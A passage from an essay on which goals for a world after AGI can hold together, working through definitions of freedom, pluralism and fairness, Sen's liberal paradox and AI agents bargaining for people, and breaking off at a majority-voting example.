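# Which goals for a world after AGI can be achieved together

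## The goals people propose for a world after AGI, and what it means for them to conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Philosophers, economists, AI researchers and company executives have described the world they would like to see once AGI exists, and they name many of the same goals. A goal here is a property that someone wants the world after AGI to have (the literature also uses the word "desideratum"). The goals usually include material plenty, personal freedom, room for people with very different values, protection from catastrophe and dictatorship, a continuing role for humans, and the chance to correct mistakes later. It is not clear that one world could have all of these, and most writers who list them do not check whether it could.

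The general problem is older than AI. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, described it in an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. Berlin argued that thinkers from Plato to Condorcet assumed that all true answers to questions about how to live must be compatible. He had believed this too, but reading Machiavelli made him doubt it. A state on the Roman model needs proud and warlike citizens, a Christian life calls for humility, and nobody can found a state on both. Berlin concluded that "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together", and he meant that the conflict lies in the goods themselves and would remain however rich or wise people became.

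The question is practical because several companies are trying to build AGI, and the choices people make along the way may be hard to undo. Dario Amodei, the head of one such company, Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

### Three attempts to say what a good outcome is

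William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research institute Forethought, writes in *Viatopia* (2026) that almost nobody has asked what should happen if the companies building AGI succeed. He distrusts detailed utopias because past ones mostly look horrible to later readers. He also thinks that solving problems one at a time is inadequate when many huge problems arrive at once and someone has to decide which comes first. He instead proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

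A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia exactly. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of getting such an outcome for certain. Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and a wasted future is worth 0. A society with a 50% chance of each just qualifies. If the bad outcome is instead a dystopia worth −100, the society needs a 75% chance of the good one. An "outcome" means the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks that no future imposed by a dictator is good can take that into account when valuing outcomes.

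MacAskill then lists conditions that would help a society whatever its goals: abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions for choosing its direction well, among them keeping many futures possible, letting better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. He calls the list provisional. Stability may conflict with keeping many futures possible, because whatever makes the arrangement hard to overturn also rules out some futures.

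*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts existing proposals into five clusters. In the first, abundance and cheap AI-assisted negotiation make cooperation more beneficial than conflict. In the second, liberal pluralism, different groups pursue their own ideas of a good life and nobody may trap anyone in theirs. The third, "waypoint futures", contains viatopia and the long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity debates its values before making irreversible commitments. In the fourth, "cosmic bargains", humanity accepts a limited part of the universe from its AI successors in return for survival. In the fifth, AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition.

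The survey treats these as ingredients that people can combine. Some combine easily, as when abundance supplies the material conditions for liberal pluralism, but others conflict. A cosmic bargain permanently settles questions that a waypoint future is supposed to leave open, and a liberal pluralist denies any agent the authority that centralised extrapolation would give to an AI. The survey also argues that people who seem to disagree about which future is best often disagree about facts. For example, people who expect attack to become much cheaper than defence will tolerate concentrated power, unlike those who mostly fear a permanent dictatorship. The survey acknowledges that its sample is limited. It draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, includes almost nothing from religious or non-Western thought, and leaves out the view that humanity should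 hand the future over to AI.

A series of workshops has asked whether any attractive arrangement would last. The call for the first, held on 14 July 2025, was *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which asked which positive equilibria are stable, "if any". Afterwards one of the organisers, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He worried that the event might instead suggest that experts were calmly handling the situation. This was one organiser's view after a single day on which ten of the thirteen talks ran for under ten minutes, so it is better evidence of how little work exists than of how hard the problem is. The second meeting, announced for December 2025 in *Upcoming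 Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, had a talk on when competition leads to recognisable values. The call for the third, in May 2026, had the same title as the first and asked whether any equilibrium preserves human values that bring no competitive advantage.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) reviews the writing of AI safety researchers, effective altruists and neighbouring groups and finds something close to a consensus on "meta-utopia" as the goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a world of many communities, each pursuing its own vision. People may leave any community, and no community may impose its vision on others. Ramsahoye adds that hardly anyone has studied how such a world would work.

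### Nine goals, weak and strong

Nine goals recur in these writings. In the table, the weak version of a goal is its least demanding interpretation, and the strong version is its most demanding. Few writers say which version they mean, and many of the conflicts exist only between strong versions. "Takeover" means that one actor, human or AI, gains lasting control that the others cannot reverse.

| Goal | Weak version | Strong version |
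|---|---|---|
| Individual freedom | People choose how to live, as long as others can do the same | Society may force people to respect each other's rights, and nothing more |
| Pluralism | Nobody may impose one way of life on everyone | Many distinct ways of life survive indefinitely |
| Collective self-government | Citizens can choose and remove those who govern them | Humans with an equal say decide every important public question |
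| Divided power | No single actor can impose outcomes on everyone else | Several independent powers exist, with no authority above them |
| Safety from takeover and catastrophe | The risk is very low over the coming decades | The risk, added up over all future time, stays very low |
| Human relevance | People have purposes worth pursuing, even where AI does better | The world cannot run without human work or human decisions |
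| Abundance | Everyone has enough for a healthy and secure life | Material limits hardly constrain anyone's plans |
| Fair shares | Everyone gains a good deal from AGI | Everyone has about the same |
| Openness to revision | People can still undo serious mistakes | No arrangement ever becomes permanent, the basic rules included |

Liberals agree on the weak version of individual freedom. For Nozick as for John Rawls, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, the state exists so that individuals can define the good life for themselves. Nozick went further. In a late book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he divides ethics into layers and allows society to enforce only the first, a set of rights against interference. Read strictly, that forbids taxing people without their consent to feed the hungry. Even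 the weak version could leave some people worse off. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects some people to refuse the benefits of AI and fears that this could produce an underclass cut off from the tools that would improve its decisions, but he still thinks it wrong to coerce them.

In the table, pluralism is a property of a world, whereas Berlin used the word for a belief about values, namely that there are many ends a rational person can live by. Someone can hold that belief without caring whether variety lasts. Nozick's scheme, for example, allows diversity without requiring it, as Bader stresses in *The framework for utopia*, a critical study of Nozick's argument. If everyone came to want the same thing, a single uniform community would be the right result under that scheme. Ramsahoye thinks a single utopia would be a loss even if everyone freely adopted it, because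 other valuable ways of life would disappear. But he also counts it as a lesser moral catastrophe if differences last forever and no process ever favours the better communities, so even he has reservations about the strong version of pluralism.

Another proposed goal is collective self-government. Amodei hopes for a revival of liberal democracy in which AI helps citizens find common ground, and he does not think governments should turn their economic policy over to a machine. Some of this has begun in Japan. *Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party that takes up problems citizens report to an AI chatbot and works them into law. The strong version of this goal resembles a proposal in the EA Forum survey, under which humans continue to understand, deliberate and decide for themselves, and developers build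 AI as a tool for thinking rather than an autonomous agent. Its supporters regard agency as part of human well-being, so they would consider even a well-meaning AI government a loss.

Self-government is about who decides, while divided power is about how many independent decision-makers there are. The weak version of divided power only requires preventing autocracy after AGI, which MacAskill puts first among the ways to keep options open in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A singleton, meaning a world with one highest decision-maker, could in principle satisfy this version if courts, provinces and voters could check the decision-maker, much as a federal constitution checks a president. The strong version requires a multipolar world, with several powers and nothing above them. The EA Forum survey leans towards the strong version but concedes that centralisation may be unavoidable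 if attack is inherently easier than defence.

Even safety, a goal that seems impossible to dispute, can mean either safety over the next fifty years or safety over all future time, and the two are very different. Most people alive today would gladly accept a constant 1% risk of irreversible catastrophe per century. But at that rate, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten thousand years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For the total risk to stay small over all future time, the risk per century has to keep falling, and the measures that could guarantee this may be far more intrusive than those that make the next fifty years safe.

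Human relevance also has several meanings, since humans can matter as workers, as political decision-makers or as people with purposes of their own. Amodei is fairly relaxed about purposes. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and he enjoys trying to bike up a mountain faster even though someone else is much better at it. He worries more about work. Humans will keep jobs for a while by doing what AI does comparatively badly, but in the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer helps. The economist Tyler Cowen, who doubts that AGI is a well-defined threshold, also chose the sources of meaning as the subject of a talk at Google DeepMind in July 2026, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*.

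Abundance is the favourite goal of company leaders. According to the Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, Amodei expects a century of biological progress in a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects the end of all disease. In his essay, Amodei proposes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economy grows 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Ten years at that rate would multiply output by about 6.2. Amodei puts output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at roughly $2,000. If the population stayed constant, that would rise to about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, which is near China's present level.

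How much abundance helps with fairness depends on whether people care about what they have or about having more than others. The engineer Eric Drexler argues, in MacAskill's summary in the Forethought newsletter, that for most people it matters far more that abundance arrives and they get some of it than that their share is large. This supports the weak version of fair shares. Amodei asks for somewhat more. He wants the developing world to catch up, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched wealthy countries and did little for poor ones. But growth cannot satisfy everyone's desire for status and other positional goods, because these have value only when some people have more of them than others.

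MacAskill's central concern is openness to revision, and he presents viatopia as an intermediate stage. One reader of the newsletter asked why that stage should ever end, and proposed the strong version of openness, a society that stays provisional "all the way down".

The word "everyone" in the table leaves open whether digital minds count. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and can be copied, and it may have interests of its own. The EA Forum survey finds that most visions either leave out this possibility or rely on an unstated assumption about whether digital minds count. Giving fair shares to eight billion humans is a very different goal from giving them to those humans and a trillion digital minds.

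### Four kinds of conflict

When someone claims that two goals are incompatible, the claim can mean four different things, and each calls for a different reply.

The hardest kind of conflict is a contradiction, where no possible world has both goals. For example, a constitution might grant a right for all time and also declare that citizens may change any rule whenever they like. No technology can reconcile these two clauses, so one of them has to be weakened, for instance by letting citizens change the right after a very broad vote. The EA Forum survey suggests this compromise for the general problem of a permanent rule against permanent rules, but warns that a rule that is hard enough to change barely differs from a permanent one.

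Goals are infeasible together when physics or a lack of resources prevents people from achieving them all. Suppose people want communities across the whole Milky Way, and also want everyone to be able to move to any of them within a hundred-year lifespan. These goals don't contradict each other, and both could be achieved in a smaller galaxy, but light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross ours. The speed of light is probably a permanent limit, but more resources or better technology can remove some other obstacles, and people often mistake a temporary shortage for a permanent limit.

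A third possibility is that both goals can be achieved together at first, but people's incentives later undo one of them. This is instability, and describing it exactly requires the idea of an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else keeps to theirs. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of the 2025 workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented an argument, developed with Allan Dafoe, that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. In the next talk, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied that equilibria that preserve welfare exist under some conditions, such as a contest between only two states.

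An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Two governments each decide whether to spend on their citizens or divert the money to military AI. If both spend on citizens, each scores 3. If only one diverts, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both divert, each scores 2. A government gains by diverting whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to neglect their citizens, although both would prefer to score 3. Now suppose that neglected citizens work badly, so that diverting alone scores only 2.5. If both governments are spending on citizens, neither gains by diverting, so decent treatment is an equilibrium. The goals are the same in both cases but the payoffs differ, and institutions can sometimes change payoffs on purpose.

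An equilibrium need not be good. Nozick wanted to identify an ideal community by the fact that none of its members would rather belong to another. Bader objects that in the real world people also stay where they are because moving costs too much or because somebody stops them. Unless they can leave without cost or coercion, their staying doesn't show that they like the place.

The last kind of conflict is unreachability, where goals could be achieved together in a lasting way but the world may be unable to get there from where it starts. The second version of the game has two equilibria, because a government whose rival diverts still does better by diverting too (2 against 1). A world that starts in the bad equilibrium stays there unless both governments change course together, even though the good one would last once reached. The EA Forum survey's main complaint about positive visions is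 that nearly all of them have this problem. They describe an end state and skip the years in which AI is advancing quickly, defences are incomplete and a "last scramble" for power could decide everything. Amodei does propose a route, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI and military strength, then offer other countries the benefits in return for their support. Whether this leads to widely shared power or to lasting dominance by the coalition depends on whether its leaders keep their word when nobody can force them to.

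### Why checking pairs is not enough

Testing goals only two at a time can miss a conflict among three or more. In a small example, a hundred people each grow 1 unit of goods a year on their own plots, and an AI-run factory could produce another 1,000 units. The three goals, in strong form, are that nobody loses property without consenting (freedom), total output is at least 1,000 units (abundance), and everyone has the same amount (fair shares). Here are three imaginary worlds.

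| World | What happens | Goods per person each year | Freedom | Abundance | Fair shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | One person owns the factory and keeps the output | Owner 1,001, all others 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ridge | The government takes the output from the owner and divides it equally | 11 each | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meadow | Nobody builds the factory | 1 each | Yes | No | Yes |

Each pair of goals holds in one of the worlds, so no two of them contradict each other. But the three cannot all hold together if the factory has a single owner who refuses to give the output away. Abundance requires the factory to run, and its output then belongs to the owner. Since the owner won't give it away and taking it would violate freedom, the owner ends up with a larger share than everyone else.

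This is a small example of an impossibility theorem, a proof that a list of premises cannot all be true at once. The well-known ones come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can decide based on what its members want. They use two more concepts, which the same three worlds can illustrate.

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options. It must cover every pair, with ties allowed, and be consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If people care only about their own goods, the factory owner ranks Harbour first, then Ridge, then Meadow, while the other ninety-nine rank Ridge first and are indifferent between Harbour and Meadow. But people can care about more than their own goods, and someone who hates coercion might rank Meadow first. Nozick's theory of utopia starts from such orderings, with each person ranking possible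 worlds by their own standards. Bader explains that because these standards differ, no world is best for everyone.

Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the first higher. All hundred people prefer Ridge to Meadow, so Ridge ranks above Meadow. The principle doesn't rank Harbour against Ridge, because the owner disagrees with the other ninety-nine. The principle is a very modest requirement, with nothing in it about majorities or fairness, so most people accept it without hesitation. When a theorem has the Pareto principle among its premises, people usually question the other premises first.

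An impossibility theorem shows that at least one premise has to be given up, but not which one. In the factory example, a follower of Nozick gives up equal shares, an egalitarian gives up the absolute right to property, and someone who loves the simple life gives up the factory. A fourth person may question the premise that the factory has only one owner, which was not one of the goals. If all hundred people own an equal part of it from the start, each receives 11 units a year, nobody is taxed, and all three goals hold. This may not last, because people are free to sell their parts, and after some years a few of them could own most of the factory. The problem is then instability rather than contradiction, and the remaining questions are how quickly ownership concentrates and whether anything short of coercion can slow it.

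Many theorems of social choice also assume that a method of decision must work whatever people prefer. Such a theorem proves that its requirements conflict under some possible set of preferences, but only observation can show whether actual people have those preferences. The theorems treat each requirement as either fully met or violated, whereas many goals can be met in degrees. A 10% tax on the factory in Harbour would raise 100 units, enough to double what each of the ninety-nine has, and would leave the owner with 901. Under the strong version of freedom, this tax is as much a violation as taking everything. Most supporters of the weak version would accept it. So would Berlin, who thought that collisions between values could be softened even when nobody can avoid them, with "so much liberty and so much equality" in each concrete case.

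## Individual freedom against unanimous preference

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that no rule for collective decisions can respect both the Pareto principle and the weak version of individual freedom in every case, even though both conditions look modest.

The theorem concerns a rule that picks an outcome from the available options based on how everyone ranks them. Sen sets three conditions. The rule must work for every combination of consistent rankings (unrestricted domain). It must never pick an outcome if everyone prefers another available one (the Pareto principle). And at least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of options (minimal liberalism). *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) defines a person as decisive over x and y if society must reject y whenever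 that person prefers x and x is available, and must reject x whenever that person prefers y and y is available. The two options are supposed to differ only in something private, such as the colour of that person's bedroom walls.

No rule meets all three conditions. The liberal condition is very weak, since it protects only one choice each for two people and allows everyone else to have no rights. Actual liberals want much more, so the result applies to them too.

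### The proof

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

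If society picks "Prude reads it", it violates Prude's freedom, because he would prefer that nobody read it and those two outcomes differ only in what he reads. If society picks "nobody reads it", it violates Lewd's freedom, because Lewd would prefer to read it and that is Lewd's own business. If society picks "Lewd reads it", it violates the Pareto principle, because both of them would rather have Prude read it. Each outcome ranks below one of the others, so the ranking is a cycle with no best option.

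The same conflict arises outside the book example. Let one person be decisive over x and y and another over z and w, with all four options different. Suppose the first person ranks them w, x, y, z, the second ranks them y, z, w, x, and everyone else puts w above x and y above z. The first person's right eliminates y, and the second person's right eliminates w. Everyone prefers w to x and y to z, so the Pareto principle eliminates x and z, and no option remains. If the two pairs share one option, the case works like the book example. If both people are decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about it is enough to create a conflict.

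Unlike Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, the proof doesn't assume that society's preferences are transitive. Economists have since looked for milder conditions under which some version of the conflict disappears. In *The preference lattice*, Curello and Sinander (2020) study a related problem in which society may rank certain options above others only if every individual consents. They find the exact condition under which this requirement is compatible with a Pareto criterion. The condition is strict, but some natural constraints satisfy it.

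### A choice about one's own mind

The conflict also arises when nothing is scarce and both people can choose independently. The example looks contrived with only a single copy of the book, since, as Pattanaik and Xu point out, deciding who gets that copy is a problem of allocation and hardly a matter for each reader alone.

AGI could make it common for people to alter their own minds. For example, two neighbours, Ruth and Milo, could each be offered a safe treatment that permanently removes anger. Ruth thinks anger belongs to a full human character. She wants to keep hers, but cares even more that Milo keeps his, because his small children copy everything he does. Milo wants to lose his own anger, but wants even more for Ruth to lose hers, because he hears it through the wall.

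| Who takes the treatment | Ruth's ranking | Milo's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1st | 4th |
| Only Ruth | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Milo | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both | 4th | 1st |

Ruth prefers to refuse the treatment whatever Milo does, and Milo prefers to accept it whatever Ruth does. If both are free to choose, only Milo takes it, even though both would have preferred that only Ruth took it. This is the same trap the two governments fell into when each diverted money to military AI, but here the cause is meddlesome preferences, which are preferences about how other people live their own lives.

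Both neighbours must be strongly meddlesome for this conflict to arise. If Milo cared more about his own mind than about Ruth's, he would rank "only Milo" above "only Ruth", and there would be no unanimous preference. A third neighbour who was pleased for Milo would also break the unanimity. In a country of millions somebody almost always dissents, so strict unanimity about other people's private lives must be very rare. But economists often use a more demanding Pareto principle, under which an outcome ranks higher if some people prefer it and nobody objects. Then two sufficiently meddlesome neighbours are enough to create the conflict if everyone else is indifferent.

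How often this would happen after AGI is an empirical question. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) argues that if a constitution protects the right actions, such conflicts will be unlikely and will do little harm when they occur. That is fairly reassuring about reading and religion, because societies have had centuries to learn which actions to protect. It is less reassuring about altering minds, because societies have hardly begun to learn which actions to protect there.

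### Weakening freedom, or redefining it

In an early reply, the economists Hillinger and Lapham argued that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. They held that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects the welfare of others. Sen answered in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) that this version of liberalism protects a freedom only as long as nobody objects to it. It requires nothing that the Pareto principle doesn't already require, and he called it an "empty box". He seems clearly right, since people need a right to read a book or express an opinion precisely when others would like to stop them.

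Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights should not enter the social ranking. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. Prude declines to read the book, which removes "Prude reads it", and Lewd decides to read it, which removes "nobody reads it". Only "Lewd reads it" is left, so society has nothing to rank and no cycle appears. But both people would still have preferred "Prude reads it". Nozick therefore gives up the Pareto principle where rights are concerned, and he argues that a believer in rights should not mind.

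His remark led to a more precise theory. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) describe a right as a set of permitted moves in a game, and support this with an example in which Sen's definition fails. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants the shirts to match and the second wants them to differ. Neither knows what the other wants, and each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad.

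| Shirts (first person, second person) | First person's ranking | Second person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| White, white | 1st | 3rd |
| White, blue | 3rd | 1st |
| Blue, white | 4th | 2nd |
| Blue, blue | 2nd | 4th |

For each person, the worst result of wearing white is their third choice, and the worst result of wearing blue is their fourth. So both wear white to avoid their fourth choice. The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the first wore white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in the colour of the second person's shirt. If the second person is decisive over that pair of outcomes, as Sen's definition of a right to choose one's shirt would suggest, society has violated their right. Yet nobody interfered with anyone, and the second person just guessed badly about what the first would wear.

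This is a good objection to Sen's definition, but a much weaker one to his theorem. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, identify which properties of a game make rights inconsistent with the Pareto criterion when rights are defined as permitted moves. Ruth and Milo are playing such a game. Each makes a permitted move, nobody violates a right, and both end up worse off than they could have been. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, stress that those who proposed the new definition never claimed it would remove the conflict.

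Describing rights as permitted moves also leaves out motives. An employer may dismiss people for many reasons, but Pattanaik and Xu observe that a right to practise one's religion is worth little if the employer may dismiss someone for practising it. The rules would have to permit dismissal only for reasons other than religion, and a description of the game without people's reasons cannot express that. Ruth's right to refuse the treatment has the same weakness if every employer in town prefers calm staff and may dismiss her for refusing.

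### Giving up rights, or ignoring meddlesome wishes

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should lapse when using it would backfire. In the book example, Prude has the right to choose "nobody reads it" over "Prude reads it". But if he uses that right, Lewd will use his own and read the book, which is worse for Prude than reading it himself. Under Gibbard's rule, Prude therefore waives his right. Lewd's right stands, since "nobody reads it" is already the worst outcome for Lewd. This breaks the cycle, and Prude reads the book, which both prefer to Lewd reading it.

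The rule works mathematically, but the waiver is odd because nobody has to agree to it. Under the rule, the two neighbours' rankings imply that Ruth should take the treatment. She might answer that she is using her right to refuse, and that what Milo does next is up to him. A right gives little protection to someone who wants to decide for herself if it disappears whenever a calculation shows that she would gain by losing it.

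Sen's own solution weakens the Pareto principle instead. It relies on what Gotoh and colleagues describe as a liberal individual, someone who wants their preferences to count only where they are compatible with other people's preferences about their own private spheres. If Milo is such a person, he still wishes Ruth would take the treatment, but he doesn't ask society to act on that wish. There is then no unanimous demand that Ruth be the one to take it, so the free outcome stands. One such person can be enough to avoid the conflict, because the Pareto principle requires unanimity.

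If no one is so restrained, society could ignore meddlesome preferences whether or not their owners agree, but somebody must then decide which preferences are meddlesome. Milo, for example, will say that Ruth's shouting isn't private because he has to listen to it. Michael Farrell, an economist whom Gotoh and colleagues quote, suggested in 1976 that society should treat outcomes that differ only in private matters as equivalent and let individuals choose among them. He admitted that drawing the boundaries would be a major political dispute. I expect that dispute to become harder when people can change their own characters, because a person's character affects everyone they live with.

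Another hope is that people will stop having such preferences. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, thought that reflecting on the paradox could influence how people form their preferences in an interdependent society. But freedom is fragile if it depends on the neighbours' tolerance. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, in which people are free only if others lack arbitrary power over them. The account's formal structure is close to Sen's condition, so it faces a version of the same paradox, and its defenders cannot easily avoid this by assuming that people won't have the preferences that cause it.

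### Contracts

If both people prefer another outcome, they could make a deal in which Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. *Lewd and Prude* (Crooked Timber, 2009) interprets the story this way, with Prude willing to read the book only if nobody else does. Similarly, Ruth could take the treatment in return for Milo's promise never to take it. In each deal, both people freely give up a right.

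But both have a reason to break the deal. Once Ruth has taken the treatment, which is permanent, Milo does best by taking it too. Similarly, Prude could turn the pages without reading. In later essays, Sen objected that someone would have to check, and that having police supervise what people read at home is a strange way to promote liberty. He also doubted that people with liberal values would offer such contracts, since a person can wish that someone else behaved differently without wanting to bind them to it.

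Courts already refuse to enforce some voluntary agreements, such as a contract to become a slave. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) looks for general rules about when a state may override voluntary contracts, and tries to justify them without appealing to any value beyond people's own welfare. The paper calls this difficult because most economists think freedom of contract follows from the Pareto principle. A promise to permanently alter one's mind for a neighbour's sake would be an obvious candidate for such a rule.

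### AI agents that bargain for everyone

AI entered this debate through chatbot training. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the standard method. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Mishra concluded that no democratic version of it can respect the private preferences of every user, so universal alignment by this route is impossible. The paper's worked example doesn't produce a conflict. One person ranks three answers 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1, so they agree only that 3 is better than 1, and answer 2 can be chosen without violating anyone's right. The theorem holds without the example, but it applies only if everyone must receive the same answers. Mishra recommended separate models for particular groups. An assistant that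 follows each user's wishes in private matters goes further and removes those matters from collective choice.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier imagines that every person has such an assistant and that the assistants negotiate with each other. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people who could bargain at no cost would settle their conflicts through private deals that benefit both sides. People rarely do this now because finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing the deal costs too much. Krier expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. In one of his examples, an agent acting for the parent of a child with asthma announces a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another route. Obadia (2026), in a programme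 thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects AI to make such costs collapse.

With agents like these, Ruth and Milo would find their deal in seconds, so they wouldn't be stuck with an outcome they both dislike merely because talking about it was awkward. But this doesn't refute Sen, since his theorem doesn't depend on bargaining being difficult. Their deal leads to the outcome that the Pareto principle favours, and Ruth ends up with an altered mind she would rather not have. Whether she is still free depends on whether freedom includes the power to trade it away.

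Bargaining also needs a starting point. Suppose Milo would give up the treatment for $1,000, and Ruth dislikes the idea of his taking it enough to pay $1,500 to prevent it. If he has the right to take it, she might pay him $1,200 to abstain. If she has the right to veto it, he would have to offer her at least $1,500, which is more than the treatment is worth to him. He goes without it in both cases, but he is $1,200 richer if the right is his. Suppose instead that Ruth has only $300 to spare. If the right is his, she can't pay him enough to abstain, so he takes the treatment. If the right is hers, she can still hold out for $1,500, so he doesn't. The law's starting point then determines what happens to Milo's mind as well as who gets the money.

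Krier accepts this. He calls the initial assignment of rights a constitutional choice and notes that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them by democratic means, which have problems of their own. Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a smoker and a non-smoker in a place where no custom establishes whose claim comes first. When Gaertner and colleagues proposed treating rights as permitted moves, Sen replied that everything depends on which moves society permits, and easier bargaining does not settle that question.

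Easier bargaining could even make meddling more effective. If a thousand neighbours would each pay $5 to keep Milo as he is, they can together offer $5,000, five times his price. Today nobody would go to the trouble of collecting the money, which protects people with unpopular habits. Krier praises agents for forming coalitions almost instantly, thinking of residents of a poor district who face a polluting factory, but neighbours who dislike someone on their street could organise just as quickly. Milo is better off by his own standards, because he prefers the money. Still, if this happened everywhere, unusual ways of life could gradually be bought out of existence, and the world would be less pluralist in the strong sense.

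The remedies for excessive demands are poorly suited to private life. Krier suggests discouraging homeowners from asking absurd prices by charging them a recurring fee proportional to the price they claim. That may be sensible for a building plot. If the same rule applied to personal liberties, someone who valued the freedom to refuse a treatment at $100,000 would owe $2,000 a year at a rate of 2%. The people who cared most about their freedom would pay the most to keep it. Krier keeps constitutional rights outside the bargaining, so the proposal doesn't require extending the fee to personal liberties.

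Sen's worry about enforcement takes a different form in Krier's proposal. Krier suggests automatic escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have performed, along with reputation systems and ordinary courts for the remaining cases. Software might confirm that Milo has kept his promise without showing anyone else what is in his mind. But Krier also gives the example of a health insurer that offers a discount to customers who let their own agents discourage them from buying sugary food. The customer's agent then acts as Sen's policeman. The customer has agreed to this, and it may be harmless if they can cancel at any time, but Ruth and Milo's agreement couldn't bind them if either could cancel it at any time. Enforcement can also fail. A reader commenting at the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objected that people with more powerful agents could deceive the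 payment system and bribe the enforcers. Krier concedes that no outside power can hold a government to its promises, and hopes that automated auditing will give governments more reason to keep them.

Threats are harder to deal with. Krier says the police should handle a person who threatens to release a pathogen, because nobody should bargain over that. But people can also threaten to do something legal. Suppose Milo doesn't want the treatment but learns from Ruth's agent that she would pay $1,500 to stop him from taking it. He can announce that he has booked an appointment and wait for an offer. The better agents are at communicating what people dislike, the easier it is to find out what to threaten them with. The law can't simply forbid this, because Milo has a right to take the treatment and only his motive distinguishes the threat from a sincere choice. Pattanaik and Xu found the same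 gap in rights defined as permitted moves.

Ruth could protect herself by instructing her agent never to pay for changes in other people's private lives. If everyone knows that she won't pay, the threat is pointless. She would then be doing voluntarily what Sen's liberal individual does, and a society could make this the default for all agents. This default, combined with firm rights over one's own body and mind and free bargaining over noise, traffic and smoke, seems the best available solution. It gives up the Pareto principle within private life, so Ruth and Milo would sometimes have to live with an outcome that neither of them ranks first or second.

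## One collective decision for people who disagree

Ruth and Milo can each make decisions about their own mind, but some questions need one answer for everyone. A world constitution either permits something or forbids it, and if a single AI system serves everybody, somebody must choose how it behaves. Such choices are compatible with pluralism only if people with different values can make them without one group imposing its values on the rest.

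Majority voting is the obvious method, but it sometimes gives no answer. Suppose AI-run industry can soon reach the resources of the solar system, and humanity has three policies to choose from. Under Wait, nobody touches them for a hundred years. Under Share, everyone alive gets an equal and permanent holding. Under Build, a single world programme starts using the resources at once.

| Group | Share of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
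|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | Wait | Share | Build |
| Sharers | 35% | Share | Build | Wait |
| Builders | 25% | Build | Wait | Share |

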